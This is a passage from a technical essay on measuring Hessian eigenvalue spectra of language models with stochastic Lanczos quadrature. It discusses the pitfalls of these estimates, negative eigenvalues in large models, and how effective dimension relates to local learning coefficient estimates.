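If H is the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the starting vector is q₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½), then Hq₁ = (0, 0, ½, 1½) and α₁ = q₁·Hq₁ = ¼ + ¾ = 1. Subtracting α₁q₁ from Hq₁ leaves (−½, −½, 0, 1), whose length is β₁ = √1.5 ≈ 1.225. Dividing by β₁ gives q₂ ≈ (−0.408, −0.408, 0, 0.816). Then Hq₂ ≈ (0, 0, 0, 2.449) and α₂ = q₂·Hq₂ = 2. After these two steps, T is a 2×2 matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and about 1.225 in both off-diagonal positions.

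| | Values, with weights in brackets |
|---|---|
| True spectrum | 0 (½), 1 (¼), 3 (¼) |
| Two steps | 0.177 (0.689), 2.823 (0.311) |
| Three steps | 0 (½), 1 (¼), 3 (¼) |

After two steps, neither Ritz value is zero, even though half of the eigenvalues are. The two-step result does match the first three moments of the spectrum exactly, with an average eigenvalue of 1, an average square of 2.5 and an average cube of 7. Its average fourth power is 19.75 instead of 20.5. In general, k steps match the moments up to the power 2k − 1. The third step recovers the full spectrum here only because the matrix has three distinct eigenvalues.

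The method can also produce a Ritz value of zero when the matrix has no zero eigenvalue. With eigenvalues −2, −1, 1 and 2 and the same starting vector, three steps give Ritz values of −1.84, 0 and 1.84, and the zero has a weight of 26%.

### From random vectors to a density

Starting from a unit vector v, Lanczos approximates a weighted spectrum in which an eigenvalue with unit eigenvector uᵢ has weight (v·uᵢ)². In the worked example, every eigenvalue had the same weight because q₁ made the same angle with all four eigenvectors. Nobody knows the eigenvectors of a language model's Hessian, but if v points in a uniformly random direction, every eigenvalue has the same expected weight. The d weights add up to 1, so each has an expected value of 1/d. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature runs Lanczos from one or more random vectors and averages the results. Replacing Hv with Fv in the same procedure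 gives the spectrum of the Fisher matrix F.

One random vector is often enough for a large model. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) prove a bound on the error that random vectors introduce in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*. For a billion parameters and a single vector, it implies less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the weighted share of eigenvalues below a given threshold differs from the true share by more than 0.01 percentage points, which is still 100,000 eigenvalues. The bound covers only the error from choosing v at random, and stopping Lanczos early adds more.

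Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) drew a smooth curve by replacing each Ritz value with a narrow bell curve whose area equals that value's weight (*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*). They tested the method on a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue. With 90 steps and ten random vectors, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012. But they smoothed both curves with a bell curve of width 0.003, so the test can't detect errors among eigenvalues much closer to zero than that.

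### What a weight can and cannot tell

One eigenvalue among d has a weight of about 1/d. In a billion-parameter model, an isolated Ritz value with a weight near 10⁻⁹ probably represents one eigenvalue, and one with a weight of 0.2 represents about 200 million. The conversion is rough for single eigenvalues because a random vector can be nearly perpendicular to an eigenvector. About one time in ten, the weight is less than a sixtieth of 1/d.

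Ten steps give ten Ritz values, however many parameters the model has, so one or two of them must represent most of the eigenvalues. In a ten-step run on a 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol found one Ritz value near zero with a weight of 1.0000 to four decimal places. This weight is not a count of zero eigenvalues, and Granziol warns that the method gives only a "moment matched spectral approximation".

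A guarantee limits where the eigenvalues can lie, but it is weak when one weight dominates. The weighted share of eigenvalues below a Ritz value is at least the total weight of the lower Ritz values, and at most that total plus the Ritz value's own weight. In the two-step example, this puts the share below 0.177 between 0 and 0.689, and the true share is ½. If the weight is 1.0000, the bounds allow practically any share. Chen and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on the number of steps, is no more helpful for short runs. It ensures no accuracy at ten steps, and it requires about 1,200 steps to ensure that the estimate misplaces eigenvalues by at most 1% of the spectrum's range on average.

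Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on a model with 168 million parameters. Their rule of thumb is that k steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/k² of the largest one. By that rule, 1,200 steps resolve eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest, while ten steps resolve only those up to 100 times smaller. For the same number of steps, resolution is somewhat worse for the Hessian than for the Fisher matrix, because Lanczos has to resolve large eigenvalues of both signs before it reaches the small ones. Meterez and colleagues also computed upper and lower bounds on the number of eigenvalues above any chosen cutoff, by adding one extra Ritz value at the cutoff. On artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, their estimates stayed accurate far into the tail of small ones. Even so, their method would not distinguish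 an exact zero from an eigenvalue ten million times smaller than the largest.

Papers nevertheless report shares of "zero" eigenvalues. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated Hessian spectra for a one-billion-parameter Llama model while training it to use very low-precision weights. They counted any eigenvalue between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero. After 80,000 training steps, 41% of the eigenvalues were zero with 3-bit weights, 55% with 2-bit weights and 63% with 1-bit weights. But the largest eigenvalue also fell, from 6 with 3-bit weights to 2 with 2-bit weights and less than 1 with 1-bit weights. If every eigenvalue shrank by the same factor, more of them would fall within the fixed range even if none became exactly zero.

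### How the estimate goes wrong

**Ghost eigenvalues.** In exact arithmetic, the Lanczos vectors stay perpendicular. On a computer, rounding errors bring back directions the algorithm has already found, so it finds the same large eigenvalue again. These copies, called ghosts, appear as clusters of nearly equal Ritz values at the ends of the spectrum, or as isolated values with weights far too small for a genuine eigenvalue. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Granziol found a ghost with a weight of 10⁻²⁷, where a genuine eigenvalue should have a weight of about 10⁻⁹.

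Reorthogonalization fixes this by storing all the earlier vectors and, at every step, subtracting the new vector's components along them. Granziol ran 25 steps on the same model with and without it. Without it, the spectrum kept its overall shape but several ghosts appeared. Granziol therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps when there isn't enough memory to store the vectors. Meterez and colleagues found that the simple recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps, regardless of number format. Ghosts mainly distort counts of outliers, since the copies split one eigenvalue's weight among them.

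Granziol and Juarev tested the effect of a badly chosen step by varying t for Pythia-160M. They used full reorthogonalization and a thousand texts from the Pile, the collection the model was trained on.

| Step t | Estimated spectrum |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Like that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers |
| 10⁻⁴ | Isolated outliers |
| 10⁻³ | Isolated outliers, slightly broadened when bfloat16 stores the Lanczos vectors |
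| 10⁻² | Like that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers |

The steps that work are about ten times smaller than the float32 values in the earlier table. The error formula would give a best step of 3 × 10⁻⁴ if the fourth derivative A were about 4,000 times the gradient B, so the assumption that A and B are equal is probably wrong. At a step of 10⁻⁵, the loss of precision that Pearlmutter described may also contribute. A typical weight would move by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than half the gap between float32 numbers near 0.02, so rounding would erase the change.

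This failure is dangerous because a smooth hump around zero without outliers could easily be mistaken for a real property of the model. The sensible precaution is to repeat the measurement with several step sizes and trust only what stays the same. The measurements for Pythia-1.4B were stable for step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

A Hessian averaged over a small sample of text equals the full Hessian plus noise, and the noise spreads eigenvalues to both sides of zero. In Pythia-12B, Granziol found that negative eigenvalues disappeared when the sample from the Pile grew. Researchers can check whether a sample is large enough by adding text and seeing whether the spectrum changes. For Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much text and found no meaningful change. Meterez and colleagues compared 10 million tokens with 100 million and found no significant difference, even among the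 small eigenvalues.

Every product also has to use the same text, with everything else that could vary between runs held fixed. Otherwise each product comes from a slightly different matrix, and it's unclear which matrix's eigenvalues Lanczos is approximating. Ghorbani and colleagues removed all randomness from the computation, including dropout, which randomly switches off units in some networks during training.

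Storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 instead of float32 made little difference to Granziol and Juarev's spectra. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored theirs in float16, another 16-bit format, and gained nothing by going from float32 to float64. The two findings are compatible if low precision mostly harms the small eigenvalues, which only runs with many Lanczos steps resolve. In that case, 16-bit storage would be fine for finding outlier eigenvalues but risky for measuring degeneracy.

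### The cost

With the difference of gradients, each Lanczos step needs two gradient passes over the chosen text. In Granziol and Juarev's timings, everything else in the step added less than 2% to the time. A ten-step run therefore needs about 20 gradient passes, which take little compute on a small sample.

Runs with many steps take much more computation and memory than short ones. Meterez and colleagues computed 1,200 Hessian-vector products, each over 10 million tokens. If a product takes as much computation as two gradients, the run took eight times the computation used to train the model, which was trained on 3 billion tokens. The stored vectors filled about 750 gigabytes, spread across 16 GPUs. Storing the same number of vectors would take 4.8 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters and 336 terabytes for one with 70 billion. The published spectra of models with 70 and 120 billion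 parameters come from runs of ten steps or fewer, without reorthogonalization.

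## What the spectra of language models show

Researchers first mapped such spectra in image classifiers. In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues reported that nearly all the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks cluster around zero, in what later papers call the bulk, while a few outliers lie far above it. Ghorbani and colleagues found the same shape in image classifiers of practical size. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Vardan Papyan split the Hessian into its Fisher part and its error part to find the source of the bulk. In VGG11, a standard image classifier, trained on handwritten digits, most of the bulk came from the error part. The same could hold for language models, which always make some errors because text is not fully predictable.

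### From a toy GPT to Pythia-1.4B

The whole Hessian of a very small transformer fits in memory. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, 2026) trained a simplified GPT on Shakespeare's text and computed its Hessian exactly. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were near zero. However, the task was much easier than language modelling, because the model only had to replace each character with the next letter of the alphabet.

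Ignashin and colleagues also checked flatness with a test that doesn't rely on the Hessian alone. They restarted training many times from the same point and tracked how far the runs spread out along each eigenvector. The spread soon levelled off along sharp directions but kept growing along directions with near-zero eigenvalues, so the near-zero directions are flat at the scale of training noise. But their formula implies that, at their learning rate of 0.001, a thousand steps are too few to distinguish a curvature of 0.01 from zero.

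The same group trained a GPT with 6.6 million parameters on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran 200 Lanczos steps. The 20 largest eigenvalues lay between 46.5 and 55.8. Ignashin and colleagues note that the checkpoint has negative eigenvalues, so it isn't a true minimum. It was also a poor language model, with a loss of 6.63 nats, equivalent to a uniform choice among about 760 tokens. They averaged each Hessian-vector product over 20 sequences, in five independent batches. If the batches changed between products, the narrow band of 20 eigenvalues could partly be an artefact.

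Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* that the eigenvalues in well-trained image classifiers and language models follow a power law, which is a more specific shape than a bulk with outliers. The k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−s) for some exponent s. If this held for every eigenvalue, none would be zero, and at a minimum λ would be exactly d/2, even if most eigenvalues were tiny. For example, if s = 1, the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the model has a billion parameters, then 99.9% of the eigenvalues would be below 0.0001. The known symmetries rule out a perfect power law at a minimum because they force some eigenvalues to be zero, but they account for only a percent or two of the parameters.

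Tang and colleagues also use the power law to predict how well a language model generalizes during training. According to the conference abstract, it does so effectively, but according to the abstract on ByteDance's website, it can do so "in some occasions".

Larger models need Lanczos runs, and the runs get shorter as the models grow:

| Model | Parameters | Text | Lanczos run |
|---|---|---|---|
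| Llama-3-1B | 1 billion | 200,000 training tokens | 100 steps, 200 random vectors |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | About 1,000 texts from the Pile | Full reorthogonalization, vectors in bfloat16 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen distillation | 1.5 billion | News, WikiText, random tokens | 25 to 30 steps in the main tests |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | The Pile, Wikipedia | 20 steps |
| DeepSeek's Llama distillation | 70 billion | 25% of WikiText-2, 1% of a news collection | 10 steps, one random vector, no reorthogonalization |
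| OpenAI's open-weight model | 120 billion | WikiText-2 in pieces of 64 tokens | 10 steps, no reorthogonalization, gradient differences with a step of 10⁻⁴ |

(A distillation here is a smaller model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1.)

In the Qwen runs, the spectrum depended strongly on the text. On random tokens, Granziol found a tall peak near zero and no outliers. On news articles, the eigenvalues fell off slowly, roughly as a power law, and there were more outliers when the sample of text was larger. In image classifiers, the number of outliers hardly depends on the sample size. The outliers of a language model's Hessian therefore seem to reflect patterns in the text, since a larger sample contains more patterns.

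Granziol and Juarev found that the Pythia-1.4B spectrum changes little across step sizes, and they conclude from this that overall curvature becomes more stable as models grow. They compared Pythia-1.4B with only one smaller model, Pythia-160M. Their conclusion is about how the spectrum changes with the measurement settings, and it is little evidence of how many eigenvalues are close to zero.

### Is the peak of the 70-billion-parameter model at zero?

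In each of Granziol's two published runs on the 70-billion-parameter Llama distillation, one of the ten Ritz values has nearly all the weight.

| | WikiText-2, 25% | News, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | 0.0145 | 0.0000011 |
| Weight of the peak | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Total weight of the other nine | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The same weight as a number of directions | 50 | 26 |
| Most negative value | −82,222 | −72,160 |
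| Most positive value | 21,408 | 23,686 |

Granziol puts the other weights "in the region of" 10⁻¹⁰ and infers that one ten-billionth of the directions affect the loss most strongly. That would be seven directions in a model with 70 billion parameters, but adding up the published weights gives 50 and 26.

Even 50 could be a severe undercount. By the rule of thumb from Meterez and colleagues, ten steps resolve only eigenvalues larger than about a hundredth of the largest (here, those above about 800). Smaller ones can be indistinguishable from the peak. With the WikiText numbers, and assuming exact arithmetic, the bounding method from Meterez and colleagues allows up to about 60,000 eigenvalues above 100 and about 6 million above 10. Numbers like these wouldn't be surprising, since image classifiers tend to have about as many outliers as classes, and this model chooses among more than 100,000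 tokens.

In a note, Granziol considers whether the peak represents true rank degeneracy, meaning that a huge number of eigenvalues are exactly zero. Granziol compares the peak, at 10⁻⁶, with the relative rounding error of float32, which is several times smaller at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and leaves the question open.

That comparison overstates the measurement's precision, because the rounding error in a computed eigenvalue scales with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, not with the eigenvalue itself. With a largest eigenvalue of 82,000 and a relative rounding error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the error is about 0.01. The peak at 0.0145 is about that size and the peak at 10⁻⁶ is thousands of times smaller, so neither can be distinguished from zero or from a small negative number.

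Rounding would also explain why the two peaks are so far apart. Granziol expects that a different random vector would probably move the WikiText peak to around 10⁻⁶. But in exact arithmetic, changing the vector would typically shift the average curvature by only about 3 × 10⁻⁶, far too little to move the peak that far. Changing the text could shift it further, but hardly by a factor of 13,000.

Even a curvature of 10⁻⁶ would matter, because 70 billion directions share it. If the weights are about 0.02 in size, the parameter vector has a length of about 5,000. If every curvature were 10⁻⁶, adding random noise of length 500 would raise the loss by ½ × 10⁻⁶ × 500² = 0.125 nats, which is a noticeable loss of quality. If every curvature were zero, the quadratic approximation would predict no rise. Granziol points out that the distinction matters less for compressing a model, where very flat directions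 are nearly as useful as exactly flat ones, but that in theory "quite flat and flat are very different". It matters a great deal for λ, because the 70 billion directions would add 35 billion to it if their curvature were 10⁻⁶, and nothing if the loss were constant along them.

Granziol also computed individual columns of the Hessian by multiplying it by a vector with a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere. In one column from Pythia-12B, 94% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, and nearly all were smaller than float32's relative rounding error. Granziol takes this as evidence that the Hessian is sparse to within machine precision. Across five columns, the share of entries below 10⁻⁹ ranged from 50% to 88%. However, a matrix this large can have a large eigenvalue even if all its entries are tiny. For example, a matrix with 11.8 billion rows and columns, in which every entry equals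 10⁻⁹, has an eigenvalue of 11.8.

### Large negative eigenvalues

In both runs on the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest negative eigenvalue is three to four times the size of the largest positive one. Granziol finds this strange for a trained model, because there seems to be a direction that would "heavily decrease the loss".

It is unclear how much the loss falls along this eigenvector. With a curvature of −82,000, the quadratic approximation predicts that a step of 0.007 lowers the loss by 2 nats. A model of this size probably has a loss of 2 nats or less on such text, and a loss can't fall below zero, so the decrease must level off within about that distance. The total drop could be far smaller than 2 nats. Evaluating the loss at a few points along the eigenvector would show whether it falls and by how much, but Granziol doesn't report such a test.

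If the negative eigenvalues are genuine, the checkpoint is not at a minimum of the loss on this text. That isn't surprising, but their size needs explaining, because negative curvature seems to be much weaker during pre-training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) measured the population Hessian, which averages over the whole text distribution rather than a small sample, throughout the pre-training of language models. Any negative eigenvalues were small compared with the largest positive one. So being short of a minimum doesn't by itself produce negative eigenvalues much larger in magnitude than the positive ones.

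Pythia-12B provides the best evidence on unfamiliar text, because its training data are public. On the Pile, which it was trained on, a larger sample removed the negative eigenvalues. On Wikipedia, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained. The Pile contains a copy of English Wikipedia, so the text can't have been entirely new to the model, although Granziol describes it as data on which the model was not trained.

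A better version of this explanation is that training lowers the average loss over a mixture of texts, and a minimum of the average needn't be a minimum for each part. Suppose the loss on 2% of the text has a curvature of −10 along some direction, and the loss on the other 98% has a curvature of 1. The average curvature is 0.78, so the training loss curves upward along that direction, but a researcher who measures only the 2% will find that the loss curves downward. The mismatch between the training text and the measured text is greater for the 70-billion-parameter model, because DeepSeek last trained it on reasoning transcripts rather than encyclopedia articles or news.

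A more extreme mismatch gives similar results. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) measured the Hessian of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on images with random labels. The trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) was 305,000, compared with 21,000 for an untrained network of the same design, and about 65% of the eigenvalues were negative. But random tokens, which are about as unfamiliar as text can be, produced no outliers in the Qwen distillation, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough to produce them. The text probably also needs patterns shared by many tokens, so that the tokens' curvatures add up instead of cancelling.

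Noise from small samples can create negative eigenvalues, as their disappearance on the Pile shows. But independent noise in each entry of the Hessian can't explain the 70-billion-parameter results. Noise of size σ would spread the eigenvalues over a semicircle reaching to ±2σ√d. To reach 82,000, σ would have to be about 0.16, and a typical eigenvalue would then have a magnitude of about 41,000. The published WikiText weights imply a typical (root-mean-square) magnitude of only 0.6. Noise from a few unusual documents could still matter, because it would affect only a few directions. However, the most negative values are similar on two different collections of text, and Granziol reports that they persisted with larger samples, within the limits of the computing budget.

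The same concern applies to the Llama-3-1B spectrum, which comes from 200,000 tokens. Li and colleagues found a balanced mix of positive and negative eigenvalues in the model's transformer layers, and almost no negative ones in its embedding. They found the same mix when they trained the model with low-precision weights, and concluded that the weights had settled near saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Their evidence for a near-zero slope is that the gradient was between 0.001 and 0.01 times as long as the weight vector. If the billion weights are each about 0.02 in size, the gradient's length is between 0.6 and 6, which is not obviously close to zero.

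A numerical error big enough to create the −82,000 value would have to come from the Hessian-vector products, because Lanczos doesn't produce values far outside the range of the matrix it works on. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol computed these products by double backpropagation, which has no step size and so avoids the errors a bad one can cause. Low precision inside the model could still corrupt the products, so it would be useful to repeat a few at higher precision.

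The risk of rounding error is greater for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, where Granziol and Juarev also found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They suggest that the model hasn't memorized the text and that this might bear on why models hallucinate, but they call their plot of the spectrum "only indicative" because they don't know the training data and didn't have the resources to vary the sample size. They see no obvious signs of rounding error. Yet a random step of length 10⁻⁴, spread over 120 billion weights, moves a typical weight by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pythia-160M's outliers had already vanished when the typical move was more than twice as large. For weights near 0.02, float32 rounding would erase most of the step unless it were concentrated on relatively few weights.

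Curvature estimates that use the loss instead of its gradient are even more sensitive to small errors. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) estimated the curvature of Qwen3-8B along 8,000 random directions, using three loss values for each, and found positive and negative values with magnitudes up to around 10⁸. The paper attributes these values to the landscape, but a three-point estimate divides by the square of the step size. The step size was 10⁻⁴, so an error of 0.01 in the loss would appear as a curvature of 10⁶.

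Of these explanations, a mismatch between the training text and the measured text fits the most evidence, especially the contrast within Pythia-12B. This explanation is well supported for that model and plausible for the 70-billion-parameter model. The 120-billion-parameter spectrum needs to be measured again with larger steps before anyone tries to explain it.

### Why the largest curvature says little about degeneracy

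Measuring only the sharpest directions takes much less compute, and several studies have followed them through training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses the top Hessian eigenvalues to show that models move from sharp regions to flatter ones early in training.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature without Hessian-vector products. They take the direction of the next training step and find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which a step in that direction would raise the loss. To find it, they double or halve a first guess until they have bracketed η_c, then narrow the range by bisection. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c.

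For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along its eigenvector, so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue. If a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies along a direction of curvature 100 and the rest along directions of curvature 1, the critical sharpness is 10.9. For Adam, which is used to train most language models, the same formula holds approximately after rescaling the model's parameters, which changes the eigenvalues.

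Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. It fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pre-training and a further stage of 50 billion tokens. They had expected the rise because the learning rate was falling, and training with smaller steps can remain stable at sharper curvature. The changes in sharpness therefore partly reflect the learning-rate schedule, and a change doesn't necessarily mean that what the model has learned has changed.

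Critical sharpness does not detect exact degeneracy. The gradient has no component along a direction in which the loss is constant, so that direction gets no weight in the average. Adding a billion unused parameters to OLMo-2 would not change its critical sharpness. The largest eigenvalue has the same limitation. Neither measure can be used to determine whether the bulk holds half of the directions or nearly all of them, or whether the bulk becomes flatter while the sharpest directions become sharper.

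### Why layer-by-layer spectra are not enough

Another possible way to reduce the computation is to treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, keeping the second derivatives within each layer and setting those between layers to zero. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix would then be those of the layers' blocks, which are much smaller matrices. Many methods for training and compressing networks assume a block-diagonal Hessian.

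Granziol and Juarev tested whether the Hessian is block-diagonal by layer in Qwen-0.6B, a 28-layer model, using WikiText. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector v and kept the part of the result belonging to one layer. Then they set v to zero outside that layer, multiplied again, and kept the same part. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would be identical. The difference was on average 0.94 times as large as the first result, and the cosine of the angle between the two results was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction.

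A layer's own block is stronger than a typical block linking it to another layer, despite the error of 0.94. Each product combines one block from the layer itself with 27 from other layers. If all 28 were equally strong, the layer's own block would supply 3.6% of the product's squared length, but a cosine of 0.31 implies that it supplies about a tenth. A picture of the matrix could therefore well look block-diagonal, even though the other 27 blocks together outweigh the layer's own.

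On a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model that Granziol and Juarev had fine-tuned on programming problems, the error was 1.21 and the cosine was 0.004. They conclude that the layers are strongly coupled, but there is reason to doubt this result. For a random vector, the contribution from a layer's own block should be roughly perpendicular to the contribution from the others, which would keep the typical error below 1 and the cosine clearly positive. Two vectors made mostly of unrelated noise would give an error above 1 and a cosine near zero. The products were also about 20 times smaller than for Qwen-0.6B, so rounding errors may have outweighed them.

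The Qwen result shows that layer-by-layer spectra can't substitute for the full spectrum. Discarding the Hessian blocks that link different layers can only make the spectrum less spread out, and it can't raise the largest eigenvalue or lower the smallest. For example, the Hessian of the loss (u + v)² has eigenvalues 4 and 0, but treating u and v as separate blocks gives 2 and 2, so the flat direction disappears. At a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative, the layer-by-layer spectrum can therefore miss flat directions that involve several layers, but it can't add false ones.

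## Turning a spectrum into an effective dimension

Researchers often want one number from a spectrum: how many directions in parameter space affect the loss. The rank would answer this, but measurements can't tell an exact zero from a very small eigenvalue. The usual substitute is the effective dimension,

N(α) = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + α),

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues and α is a positive cutoff. An eigenvalue a hundred times larger than α adds 0.99 to the count, one equal to α adds ½, and one a hundred times smaller adds 0.01.

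### A count of well-determined parameters

MacKay derived this count in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), within a framework credited to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. MacKay fitted a curve to noisy data as a weighted sum of k fixed functions, with a prior that pulls every weight towards zero. Along each eigenvector, the best compromise between prior and data is the best-fitting value multiplied by μᵢ/(μᵢ + α), where μᵢ measures how strongly the data determine the weight and α how strongly the prior does. This multiplier is how far the data pull the weight from zero towards its best-fitting value, as a fraction of the full distance. MacKay called the sum of these fractions the number of good parameter measurements and used it to estimate the noise in the data. A fitted curve absorbs about one unit of noise for each well-determined parameter, so allowing for all k parameters would overcorrect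 if the data leave many undetermined.

A simpler method is to count the eigenvalues above α. This hard count jumps whenever an eigenvalue crosses α, while N(α) changes smoothly, so small measurement errors affect it less. N(α) also includes the eigenvalues below α at reduced weight, and a billion tiny contributions can add up to more than all the large ones.

The formula breaks down for negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −α/2 subtracts 1 from the count, and one close to −α changes it by an arbitrarily large amount. The effective dimension is therefore safe to compute from the Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, but not from the Hessian at a checkpoint that isn't a minimum.

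Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, used the effective dimension of the Hessian to predict how well networks generalize. They trained image classifiers of the same design at increasing widths. Among networks wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, the effective dimension rose and fell with the loss on new images, although they computed it from the training data alone. They used only 100 eigenvalues, arguing that the many eigenvalues near zero contribute little, so the effective dimension they computed could not exceed 100. An undercount may do little harm when ranking similar networks, but it matters more when counting the directions that affect the loss.

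A Lanczos run can estimate N(α) without a full list of eigenvalues. The estimate is d times the weighted average of θ/(θ + α) over the Ritz values θ. For the earlier example matrix, with eigenvalues 0, 0, 1 and 3, two Lanczos steps gave Ritz values of 0.177 and 2.823. At α = 1 these give an effective dimension of 1.33, close to the true 1.25. At α = 0.01 they give 3.85 instead of 1.99, because neither Ritz value is near zero. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, stopping Lanczos early can only raise the estimate, apart from rounding errors and random variation from the starting vector.

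### Half the count is an LLC estimate

On a quadratic loss, the effective dimension is exactly twice the estimated local learning coefficient. The estimator draws parameters w near the checkpoint w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ[L(w) − L(w*)] − ½γ|w − w*|²),

where nβ is the inverse temperature and γ the localization strength. The estimate λ̂ is nβ times the average of L(w) − L(w*) over the draws.

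Let xᵢ be the displacement along the i-th eigenvector. If the loss is quadratic, then L(w) − L(w*) = ½Σ μᵢxᵢ². The exponent becomes −½Σ (nβμᵢ + γ)xᵢ², so the xᵢ are independent Gaussian variables and the average of xᵢ² is 1/(nβμᵢ + γ). Therefore

λ̂ = nβ · ½ Σ μᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ) = ½ Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + γ/(nβ)) = ½N(α), with α = γ/(nβ).

Ji and colleagues give the same formula for single components of a model and identify it as half of MacKay's count.

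On a quadratic loss, then, λ̂ depends on γ and nβ only through their ratio, γ/(nβ). As this ratio goes to zero, λ̂ approaches half the rank, which is the true λ. At any positive ratio, λ̂ is lower because every direction with a small curvature counts for less than ½.

Negative curvature weaker than α lowers λ̂. If the negative curvature is stronger than α, the localizing pull can't keep the draws near the checkpoint, and the average doesn't exist.

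A real loss can also have quartic directions. Each adds nothing to N(α) but about ¼ to λ̂ when the pull is weak enough, so comparing λ̂ with ½N(α) is a way to look for degeneracy that the Hessian misses.

### Three spectra

How much the choice of α matters depends on the shape of the spectrum. Consider three models with a billion parameters each:

- The gapped spectrum has 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1, and the rest equal 10⁻¹⁶.
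- In the power-law spectrum, the k-th largest eigenvalue is k^(−5/3).
- In the uniform spectrum, every eigenvalue is 10⁻⁶.

| α | Gapped | Power law | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 125 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 500 | 9.9 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 7,900 | 500 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,010 | 125,000 | 990 million |

For the gapped spectrum, the count stays within about 1% of 1,000 while α changes by a factor of 100,000, so any cutoff inside the gap gives nearly the same answer. This requires a very wide gap because there are so many small eigenvalues. If they were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁶, they would add about 100,000 to the count at α = 10⁻⁸.

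The power-law spectrum has no such range. Replacing the sum with an integral gives N(α) ≈ 1.98α^(−0.6), so the count roughly quadruples each time α falls by a factor of ten. The hard count is α^(−0.6), about half as large, and grows at the same rate. An LLC estimate would change by the same factor. With γ = 1, raising nβ from 10,000 to a million would raise λ̂ from about 250 to about 3,900, with no change in the model. Using only the 100 largest eigenvalues, as Maddox and colleagues did for their image classifiers, would give a count of about 100 at α = 10⁻⁶ instead of 7,900. The exponent 5/3 is realistic because it reproduces the growth that Ji and colleagues measured for components of Pythia-1B, whose spectrum has no gap.

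For the uniform spectrum, the soft and hard counts can differ greatly. At α = 10⁻³ no eigenvalue lies above the cutoff, so the hard count is zero, but the effective dimension is about a million because each of the billion directions adds a thousandth. The effective dimension alone doesn't reveal that the hard count is zero. At α = 1 it is 1,000, the same as for the gapped spectrum at α = 10⁻⁴, although no direction adds more than a millionth. Lowering α would distinguish the two spectra, because each tenfold reduction would raise the uniform spectrum's effective dimension tenfold but barely change the gapped spectrum's.

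If the loss is exactly quadratic, all three models have the same λ of 500 million, because every eigenvalue is positive. An estimate would approach this value only once α was well below most of the eigenvalues, which for the gapped spectrum means far below 10⁻¹⁶. So a model can have a small effective dimension at one cutoff without any exact degeneracy.

A model with a gapless spectrum therefore has an effective dimension only at a stated cutoff. A report of N(α) should give α, the units of the weights and the loss, and preferably the count at several other cutoffs. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, even the shape of the spectrum is uncertain, because a peak that can't be distinguished from zero is consistent with both a gapped and a uniform spectrum.

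### What can set the resolution

**Sample size.** MacKay's eigenvalues measure the curvature of the misfit summed over all the data, so they grow with the size of the dataset. For the average loss over n observations, the equivalent cutoff is α = a/n, where a is one over the variance of the prior on each weight. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a = 2,500. If each token counts as one observation, α is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a billion tokens and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for a trillion. The power-law spectrum's effective dimension would then be about 4,600 for a billion tokens and about 290,000 for a trillion. It rises even though the landscape is the same, because more data can determine more of the weak directions.

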